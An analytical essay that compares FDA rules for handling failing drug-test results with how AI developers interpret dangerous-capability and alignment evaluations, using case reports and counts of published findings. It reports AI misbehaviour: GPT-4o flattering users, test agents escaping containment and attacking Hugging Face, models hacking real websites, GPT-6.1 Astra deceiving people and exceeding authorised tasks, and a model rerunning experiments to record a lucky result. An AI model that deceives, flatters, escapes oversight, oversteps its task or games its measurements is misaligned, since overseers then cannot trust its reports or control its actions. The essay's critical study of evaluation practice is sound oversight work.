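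Drug manufacturers regularly get suspicious test results, and American regulators have written detailed rules for handling them. A laboratory tests samples from each batch of a drug, for example to check that tablets contain the right amount of the active ingredient. A result outside the permitted range is called out of specification. It may mean that the batch is bad or that someone in the laboratory made a mistake.

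Some companies used to retest a batch until it passed and then release it on the basis of that one result. BioPharm International calls this practice, known as "testing into compliance", the worst abuse of statistics in this area. In 1992 the US government sued the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories over its testing and manufacturing. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (1993), Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey limited retesting, averaging and the dismissal of results as outliers. He ruled that a company must decide in advance when retesting will end, and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory by then.

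Wolin found that Barr had broken manufacturing rules and gave it a year to show that its processes worked, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter. The FDA soon incorporated the ruling into its guide for laboratory inspectors, the newsletter reported in *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*.

The FDA's current advice is in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). The law requires a company to investigate every failing result, even if it has already rejected the batch, because other batches may have the same fault. The laboratory supervisor first checks the calculations, instruments and chemicals without assuming a cause. Where possible, staff re-examine the solutions that produced the result, for instance by running one through the instrument again if they suspect a brief malfunction.

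The laboratory may void the result only if it finds clear evidence of its own error. If the evidence is unclear, the company has to investigate the whole manufacturing process. It may retest the original sample, but a different analyst should do the work, and the company must set the maximum number of retests beforehand. If nobody finds a laboratory error, passing retests don't cancel the failure. The company has to report all the results and consider them together when deciding whether to release the batch. It can't hide a failing result in an average or discard it just because it is far from the others.

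Several of the rules prevent staff from deciding whether a result counts based on whether they like it. An analyst who spills a sample should record the mistake immediately and not finish the test just to see the result. If an instrument turns out to have been faulty, the laboratory should set aside all the data collected while it was faulty, including the passing results. AI evaluators could easily adopt both rules. If a tool broke during a hacking test, they would record the fault before seeing the score, and a flaw that voided one model's bad result would also void the good results from the same setup.

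The FDA also expects laboratory errors to be rare, so a company that keeps blaming its failures on the laboratory has to explain why the laboratory is so unreliable. But the rules are somewhat one-sided, because only a failing result triggers a formal investigation. The FDA partly makes up for this in its guidance by advising companies to be concerned about results that barely pass.

Strict rules also have drawbacks. BioPharm International criticised the statistics behind the Barr ruling and pointed out that 5% of tests might fail even when the product is good. At that rate, a company that ran 20 independent tests on good batches would have a 64% chance of at least one failure, which it would then have to investigate. Because the rules applied to the whole industry, it is also hard to tell how many bad batches they kept off the market.

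Joel Davis, a former FDA official, warned in the Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented* that if inspectors applied the ruling too rigidly, companies might drop tests that the law didn't require, so that nobody could misread the results. AI developers could drop tests even more easily, because so much of their safety testing is voluntary. Rules on reinterpreting failing results would therefore work much better alongside a list of required tests.

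## Case reports from AI developers

AI developers mostly write their own rules for handling a bad test result, and outsiders see only what the companies publish or what comes out when something goes wrong. For a handful of decisions, this public information is enough to trace what happened from the first result to what people learned later. The best documented is Anthropic's judgment in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher.

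### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that the model could take over the whole job of a junior remote researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the company had built automated research tasks to help it decide. A low score would be good evidence that a model was below the threshold. A high score would require the company to look more closely, but wouldn't prove that the model had reached the threshold.

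| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mark set by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 190 times faster (427 with an experimental setup) | 100 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times |
| Set of small research projects | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Writing a compiler for an unusual language, hard tests | 65.8% | 90% |

The model scored above most of the thresholds. With the experimental setup, it also beat the speed-up that Anthropic thought an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve. Anthropic concluded that most of the tests were saturated, meaning the model scored too well for them to help rule anything out, and said it would probably stop using them.

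Anthropic still had records of Opus 4.6 failing real research tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. But it based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (software built around a model to help it complete long tasks). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said likely, and two said the model could already do it.

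Anthropic then contacted the five who had said "likely" or "already". Several had given other answers that didn't seem to fit. For example, some thought the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its final count, none of the 16 believed the model could replace a junior researcher.

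It's reasonable to query answers that contradict each other. But Anthropic contacted all five, although only several had contradicted themselves, and it selected them because their answers implied more risk. The number of people who thought the model could do the job could therefore only go down. If all five had misread the question or changed their minds, some of the other eleven might well have done so too, perhaps because they had imagined a harder threshold than the real one. Anthropic could have contacted everyone whose answers conflicted, including anyone who called replacement unlikely while reporting that the model had multiplied their output. (Estimates of the gain in productivity ran from 30% to 700%.)

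The choice of respondents probably also lowered the estimates. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, while this one deliberately included people in other roles. Anthropic reasonably explained that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who use a model less know less about what it can do. Someone who had never seen the model's score on a task more than double with the experimental setup would have had trouble guessing what three months of improvements might achieve.

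The chief executive and the safety officer decided that the model had not reached the threshold. Anthropic had not fixed in advance how many positive answers would count against the model. It had said only that it would expect "many" across most kinds of work. Five out of 16 is less than a third, so Anthropic could probably have reached the same decision on the first set of answers. The follow-ups reduced the positive answers from five to none, which mattered more for how certain the decision looked than for the decision itself.

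Anthropic was fairly open about its doubts. It said the case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model and that the model was in a "gray zone". It also did most of what crossing the threshold would have required: it already had the necessary security in place, and it published a report, reviewed separately by METR (2026), arguing that the model was unlikely to sabotage its work. Declaring the threshold met would therefore have required little more of Anthropic, which weakens any suspicion that it needed to rule it out.

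Those doubts were much less visible in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month. The report rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". It summarized the survey by stating that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but didn't mention that five had first answered differently, which readers could learn only from the system card.

### METR's review

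METR spent about two months examining the argument about automated research, under terms that gave Anthropic a say over publication. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the problems. A serious one was that the lowest answer option covered everything below a 50% chance. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, they would have chosen the same answer as people who thought the chance was zero. Even a unanimous result therefore could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting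 people write in any percentage.

Another problem was that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. METR reported more accurately that one participant had given no direct answer and that the other fifteen, after the follow-ups, put the chance below 50%. This was only one person, but Anthropic could have marked the answer as missing and instead chose the reassuring interpretation.

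The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs to the decision. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems minor and thought mentioning the survey's purpose was not inappropriate in itself.

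METR also classed the follow-ups as a minor problem. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey, but had no reason to think that anyone had strongly pressured these five. It had seen only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations, so it could not rule out pressure. Still, nothing METR reported suggests bad faith.

METR doubted that staff could judge such questions accurately, citing its 2025 trial in which programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI in the same way, the survey would have exaggerated the model's abilities, and the five high answers would be the ones to doubt. METR's criticisms therefore don't all suggest that the survey erred in the same direction, although the ones about its design mostly do.

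METR's last major objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which treated the inability to automate research fully as enough to keep the risk low. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing everyone. Models might do all the programming, experiments and analysis, for example, while people chose the overall direction. Even a perfect survey about replacing junior staff wouldn't have ruled that out.

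METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private evidence also pointed towards lower risk, but METR didn't think it was enough without the outside evidence.

So Anthropic appears to have reached the right answer through a lopsided process. A tally of signed errors would show no missed hazard here. But most of the outside evidence that settled the question came after the release, and the same process might give the wrong answer for the next model.

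### The same question about the next model

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. This time the company didn't follow up on anyone's answers.

| Could the model replace a junior researcher? | Opus 4.6, first answers | Opus 4.6, after follow-ups | Mythos Preview, no follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Within three months (for Mythos, a 50% chance) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
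| Everyone else | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 18 |

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the five high answers and said it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had the last time. That expectation came from a one-sided review, because Anthropic had questioned only people who gave high answers and didn't know whether the others would also change theirs. It was right, though, to publish the answers as people gave them.

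The first answers for the two models are almost identical, with 5 of 16 people giving a high answer for Opus 4.6 and 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much more capable, so we would expect it to get more high answers if the survey measured ability well. Staff may have come to expect more of a junior researcher as the models improved, or samples this small may be too noisy. Either way, the survey was poor at detecting the change it was meant to detect.

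Anthropic no longer relied on it as heavily. Its revised policy had replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model would meet only if it could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The safety officer concluded, mainly from talking to employees and watching how they worked, that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers. Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to show why. In one, the model was trying to make some code faster and ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an unusually fast run as its new best result.

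A second warning sign was that the model's abilities had improved faster than the previous trend, which could have meant that AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic attributed the gains to other causes and concluded that the model hadn't reached the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. By August, it was reporting signs that its models' ability to do research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had newer models by then, so this doesn't show that the April decision was wrong.

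Anthropic also had to interpret a biology threshold in its policy, which referred to models that could "significantly help" certain groups create new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, since they make almost any team more productive. It rejected that reading because the threshold was meant to capture a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably reword the policy.

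It had done so by August, when it narrowed the threshold to models that substitute for scarce human expertise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other ways a model could help. He expects leading AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He thinks the companies have mostly made good decisions so far, but that they should require much better evidence before loosening a rule when a model is about to break it.

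Anthropic has also rechecked at least one reassuring result. While testing Mythos Preview, staff found a bug that had limited how much text the models could take in at once, which could have made earlier models look weaker than they were. They reran the tests on Opus 4.6, published the updated scores and found no reason to change their earlier conclusions. They did the recheck because the bug affected every model, much like the FDA's rule for a faulty instrument.

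### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to go ahead with releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update did well on automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk that the model would become sycophantic, meaning that it would flatter users and agree with them too readily, but the tests used to approve releases didn't measure this. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update on 25 April.

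Users quickly noticed that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas and encouraging people to act on impulse or anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and called the release the wrong decision. One likely cause was that OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery. Users' preference for flattery may also have made the user trial look good. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the numbers looked good.

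OpenAI trusted its numbers over its staff's impressions, whereas Anthropic set aside its saturated tests and relied on what its staff thought of Opus 4.6. Each company had a sensible argument for its choice, and each gave more weight to the more reassuring evidence. Two cases don't establish a habit, but a company that chooses which kind of evidence to trust after seeing both can easily reach the answer it wants, even without meaning to.

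Blaming OpenAI may also be too harsh, because we don't know how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they felt that way about half of all updates, their doubts were weak evidence, and acting on them every time would have held back many good updates. OpenAI's mistake came to light within days because millions of people could see the flattery. A developer that misjudged a model's ability to help with a biological weapon would get no such feedback.

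### The agents that got out

The most serious accusation against a developer is about warnings it may never have read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

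The state makes this allegation on information and belief, and no court has yet decided whether it is true. In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was running these tests under strict control, and later admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

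According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The company has called the attack a "warning shot". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and continually tests whether they can get out.

"Ignored" and "missed" describe different failures. If staff saw the signs and decided they were harmless, they wrongly reinterpreted a failing result. If nobody saw the signs, there was no result to reinterpret, and OpenAI's mistake was trusting its containment without checking it closely enough. The complaint allows for either, and OpenAI's account fits the second. Nobody outside the company has shown who saw what, or who decided what to do about it.

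The events at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records. According to thezvi, it found that models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed, and one-sided review would have missed these problems because it doesn't cover runs that staff haven't flagged.

A reviewer who picked 1,000 of those 141,006 runs at random would have had only about a 2% chance of including one of the three attack incidents. But a reviewer who checked whether the model could reach the internet could have found the fault in any run. Checking the setup is therefore much more efficient than waiting for a sample to include a rare run that goes badly wrong.

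In August, Anthropic raised its published rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported. Some of that change reflects newer models and new evidence, so we can't attribute all of it to an error in the February rating.

### Decisions on the side of caution

Anthropic made its best-known cautious decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The result worried Anthropic but didn't clearly put the model over the threshold for stronger safeguards.

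Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it could have argued that a good plan on paper is far from a weapon. It released the model with the safeguards, which included filters to block help with biological weapons and better protection against theft. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said that it had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards, and that it might loosen them if later tests showed they weren't needed.

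Nobody has established whether this was a false alarm. The laboratory trial in which novices did no better with mid-2025 AI models than without them is some evidence that the danger was lower than Anthropic feared, but it was too small to settle the matter. Although Anthropic judged the result cautiously, it may have been too optimistic about its safeguards, which it didn't apply everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the filters were off for eleven months in exchanges with the company's contractors. When Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, it also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

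OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that lets a model browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent reached the High level in biology, but treated it as High and released it with the corresponding safeguards. It used the same reasoning for GPT-5 a few weeks later. Again, no later measurement has shown whether the safeguards were necessary.

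Both companies treated an unclear result as a failing one rather than explaining it away. But each released its product on the day it announced that decision. Their caution made the launch more expensive and more awkward for some biologists with legitimate questions, but did not stop it.

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI could have blamed artificial test scenarios or released the model with extra monitoring, but it withheld the model and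 released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't find out how it would have behaved. The decision does show that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release because a model failed a behavioural test. However, OpenAI made it only two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when another incident could have been disastrous for the company. A company that wants to release a model normally has a reason to favour the reassuring interpretation of a failed test, but after a public failure it may have more to lose by releasing a bad model than by delaying it. OpenAI's caution is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary circumstances.

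### Can an alarming result be good publicity?

Some critics think these cautious decisions are partly advertising, because a company that warns that its model might help someone build a weapon is also telling customers and investors how powerful the model is. Critics accused OpenAI of this in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2021, the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's sales claims and repeats them as warnings, which a company can also do with its own product.

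If the critics are right, developers have an incentive to exaggerate danger as well as to play it down, and some cautious decisions would be errors in the pessimistic direction. The argument is most convincing when a developer gives up little by raising the alarm. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI could both announce that they were taking biological risks seriously while still selling the products concerned.

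Publicity might push developers towards alarm about a model's capabilities without having the same effect on how they judge its behaviour. A model that is dangerously good at biology sounds impressive, but one that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions sounds defective. OpenAI gained little obvious prestige from announcing that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its alignment tests, and it lost a launch.

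The Opus 4.6 decision is also hard to explain this way. Anthropic could have announced that it had built a model capable of replacing its own junior researchers, which would have made headlines around the world. Five of its staff had given it some basis for doing so, and it had already done most of the safety work that crossing the threshold would require. It ruled the threshold out instead. (It did add that models in the near future would probably cross it, so it didn't give up the publicity entirely.)

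A company's motive doesn't tell us whether its warning is correct. Merck had a commercial reason to claim that naproxen protected the heart. The drug probably did, but far too little to explain the result. A developer can likewise enjoy the attention a warning brings and still be right about the danger. Testing the model again would help settle the question, ideally with people who gain nothing from either answer.

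### Which cases become public

Detailed cases can show how a judgment went wrong, or nearly did, which averages can't. They show, for example, that Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, and that OpenAI heard doubts from its testers before it released the GPT-4o update. They also disprove the claims that developers always interpret unclear results in favour of release and that they always review reassuring and alarming answers in the same way.

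But we can't tell from these cases how often either thing happens. As with the engineering disasters, the mistakes that become public are mostly those that caused visible harm, such as the flattering update and the attack on Hugging Face. If a company rightly decides that an alarming score came from a broken test, newspapers have little reason to report it.

Reports of caution are also skewed, because companies like to announce decisions that make them look responsible. We are less likely to hear that a team delayed a model for three weeks because of a false alarm, or abandoned a version before it had a name. Even when a company decides not to release a model, it can be hard to tell whether caution was the reason. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model, known as Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. thezvi suggested that the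 model might be too dangerous to release, that releasing it might help competitors, or that it might just be specialised for internal work.

Both kinds of selection also depend on how open a company is. Anthropic takes up more space here than its rivals largely because it published the original split of 11, 3 and 2, described the follow-ups and gave METR further details. A company that had published only the final "none of 16", or hadn't surveyed its staff at all, would have given critics much less to criticize. Judging developers by the number of embarrassing details in their reports would therefore encourage them to publish fewer of those details.

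## Counts across many evaluation reports

Researchers can avoid relying on famous cases by counting every published finding or every system card in a period. Several teams have done this to study whether companies respond to outside evaluators, who runs the tests, and how much developers reveal about them. But none recorded whether developers' conclusions turned out to be right, which limits what their counts can show about optimism.

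### Outside findings and public responses

In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations wrote about leading AI models between March 2023 and August 2026, and sorted the findings.

| Findings | Number |
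|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that could pose a credible hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

A finding counted among the 211 only if it was adverse, rested on empirical evidence and concerned a model or developer that readers could identify. It also had to describe a possible hazard under AI developers' own published safety frameworks, so companies can't easily object that the standard wasn't theirs. Casper and his co-authors set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

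A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. By these rules, companies had responded to 14% of the significant-risk findings.

The attribution rule leaves little room for opinion, but classifying the findings also requires judging whether a hazard is credible and whether a response is proportionate. The authors did the classification themselves, and they argue for formal oversight of how companies respond to outside evaluations, so a team with other views might have reached a somewhat different figure.

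### Why silence isn't dismissal

Suppose outside evaluators report that a model gives dangerous chemistry advice to anyone who claims to be a teacher. The company might train its next model to refuse, without mentioning the evaluators. Its staff might already have fixed the problem, or they might investigate and find that the evaluators had tested a version without the filters that customers get. Or they might read the report and do nothing. All four would count as no response, although the company ignored the finding only in the last case.

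Companies often have time to act before the public hears about a problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies. It assumes that the evaluators would share their full findings with the developer before publishing anything, as METR has done in pilot projects. Under one option it describes, the evaluators would announce only that a review had taken place, so outsiders could not judge whether the developer had fixed anything.

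A company may also have reasons to doubt an outside finding. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. However, these limits probably lead evaluators to miss dangerous abilities more often than to report ones that don't exist. If evaluators can get a model to show a dangerous ability with little time and poor tools, the company could probably get it to show more of that ability.

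Researchers who study other corporate disclosures have the same difficulty. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, acknowledges that relying on public documents probably makes companies look less careful than they are. It also warns that a company can acknowledge a risk without doing anything effective about it. The Belfer Center researchers largely avoided this second problem by requiring a specific mitigation, but they therefore missed more of the fixes that companies didn't disclose.

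Quiet fixes could raise these counts a great deal. If companies had quietly fixed half of the other 154 problems, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings (57%) instead of 25. If they had fixed a tenth, the figure would be about 22%. The paper's conclusion is narrower, that there is little public evidence that companies consistently respond in ways outsiders can trace and verify. That seems right, and it matters because a company that asks the public to trust its responses should be able to show that it dealt with more than one in seven findings.

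Governments didn't respond much more visibly. The authors found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), with binding action in only one case. Policymakers have no model to release, so a commercial motive can't be the only reason findings go unanswered. Another reason may be that organisations of all kinds rarely write down which report changed their minds.

We would also need to know how companies respond to reassuring findings. If they publicized most of the reassuring outside findings but answered few of the alarming ones, that would be evidence of a lopsided process. The other 909 findings in the collection can't simply be used as a comparison group, because some may be adverse findings that were excluded for another reason, such as not identifying a model. Even a company that ignored every adverse finding wouldn't have been too optimistic about the ones the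 evaluators got wrong.

### Who runs the tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several companies' system cards, and some get money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than expected by chance. These findings rely only on what evaluators and funders disclose, so some financial ties are probably missing.

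This arrangement gives some reason to expect optimism, as it did with the auditors. Ho and Berg (2025) suggest in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that readers might trust outside tests of biological risk more, because AI companies could have an incentive to test too little or underreport their findings to avoid extra safety work.

An outside test can be less strict than a company's own. Company staff can often use better tools, run more attempts and work with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. An outside group with a week and ordinary access may underestimate the model's abilities, even if the group would be happy to find a problem. Philanthropic funders who worry about AI could also push evaluators towards alarm. Because several developers use the same evaluators, a mistake in one group's method could affect many system cards.

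Every evaluation also counts equally toward the 68%, although one outside test might have decided a release while ten internal ones only confirmed that the model could answer textbook questions. To tell from this map whether developers lean optimistic, researchers would need cases in which a developer and an outsider tested the same model for the same ability, and a later measurement showing whose result was more accurate.

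### What developers leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looked more closely at three system cards from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared their chemical and biological tests with the STREAM reporting standard, which all three developers had helped to write. For each test, it rated each applicable criterion as fully met, partly met or not met.

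| System card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported test | 5 of 19 |

Two of the three researchers scored most tests independently, but only one initially scored Gemini because time was short. All three then discussed the scores and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They also sent their judgments, both favourable and unfavourable, to the companies' safety teams and invited objections, though the teams presumably had more reason to dispute the unfavourable ones.

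These were among the most detailed system cards available at the time, so a typical one was probably worse. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three developers had at least partly met the standard, but none had met the other seven even partly. None had given an example question, full details of how it elicited the model's abilities, or a concrete account of what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

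That last omission makes it much easier to reinterpret a failing result without anyone noticing. OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published a mark for many of its tests, but neither stated what combination of scores would have led to the opposite verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They propose that developers publish which results would suggest a higher risk, without promising to be bound by them.

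McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade the reporting of tests, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions. A low mark therefore doesn't mean that a developer was wrong, because the developer may have reached the right conclusion and explained it badly. A useless test could also get a high mark if it was described in full detail.

Two of the examples Reed and colleagues discuss do have a direction, however. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 had both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It used a multiple-choice version in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet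 access. The easier version therefore hid an improvement in models that already scored well above the experts.

In the other example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (For one of the six, the experts had taken the harder virology test and the model the easier one, so that comparison flattered the model.)

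In both examples, the developer left out something that would have made the model look more dangerous. But Reed and colleagues chose these examples to show why the criteria matter, so we can't use them to estimate an average. SecureBio also published its recommended method only after the o3 system card came out. In that card, OpenAI had made the test on laboratory protocols harder by removing the multiple-choice answers, which we wouldn't expect from a company that was consistently looking for easy versions.

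### The argument over o3

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) argued that the main problem was how companies reasoned from test scores to a verdict. Its leading example was OpenAI's o3, whose system card reported four biology tests. OpenAI described the first as close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have put them at its High level. It didn't explain why o3 fell short of that level, or what score would have changed its conclusion.

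Stein-Perlman thought the scores seemed to suggest o3 was dangerous and certainly didn't rule that out. He made similar complaints about Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although he accepted that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest its model was safe. He also argued that developers' elicitation was often poor and gave several examples.

| Test | Developer's score | Score with a stronger setup |
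|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 (METR) |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research | About 0.15 | About 0.72 |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% |

These three cases come closer to signed errors than anything in the larger counts, and all three errors are positive. But Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked, and Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. A list of elicitation failures will also always show errors in the same direction.

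A wrong score doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. Stein-Perlman thought Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities was correct, even though the scores behind it were badly mistaken. Google DeepMind corrected its own figure by counting several attempts instead of one, even though this made its model look more capable.

Some developers set risk thresholds that were hard to interpret. In an Anthropic trial that scored people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those with only internet access scored 25%. The company set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg point out that this seems to require a score of 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, but if they couldn't exceed 100%, no model could have reached the threshold.

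A reader who replied to Stein-Perlman defended very high thresholds, arguing that models do better on tests than in real use because tests don't require a long memory or continual learning. This is a sensible reason to set the threshold above a human expert's score, but it doesn't justify one that no model could reach. Developers would still need to explain how far above the experts a model has to score.

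Four days after Stein-Perlman's review, Ho and Berg published their own, which covered eight companies. They thought a low score was good evidence that a model posed little extra biological risk, but that a high score was highly ambiguous. Written tests don't measure manual skill, and someone who wants to make a weapon also needs a laboratory. OpenAI's conclusion about o3 can be defended on those grounds, although OpenAI didn't make that defence in its system card. The card's section on biological risk was also much shorter than those for OpenAI's earlier models.

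Because of the same ambiguity, Ho and Berg agreed that Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They considered OpenAI's o4-mini, which shared a system card with o3, broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. Within a few weeks, the two developers had seen ambiguous biology results and made opposite decisions, because OpenAI needed evidence that a model was above the risk threshold, while Anthropic needed evidence that it was below.

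Later evidence hasn't settled who was right about o3. SecureBio's harder virology test made the model look more dangerous than OpenAI's version had, but the small laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. OpenAI's threshold was about helping novices, so its verdict may well have been correct.

In a comment on his own post, Stein-Perlman wondered whether any of this mattered, since he didn't expect test results to affect companies' decisions much. That now looks too pessimistic, because OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed alignment tests. If results affect releases, how companies interpret them matters more.

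Developers have published more since then, but the gap hasn't closed completely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. These sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and clear rules on who decides. Anthropic, for example, set no threshold for its staff survey about Opus 4.6. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating their comparison for newer models. Doing so for the system cards of late 2026 would show how many developers now state what result would change their conclusion.

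### Companies that publish almost nothing

The companies in these comparisons are unusually open. In 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on biological tests from four of the eight companies they looked at: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

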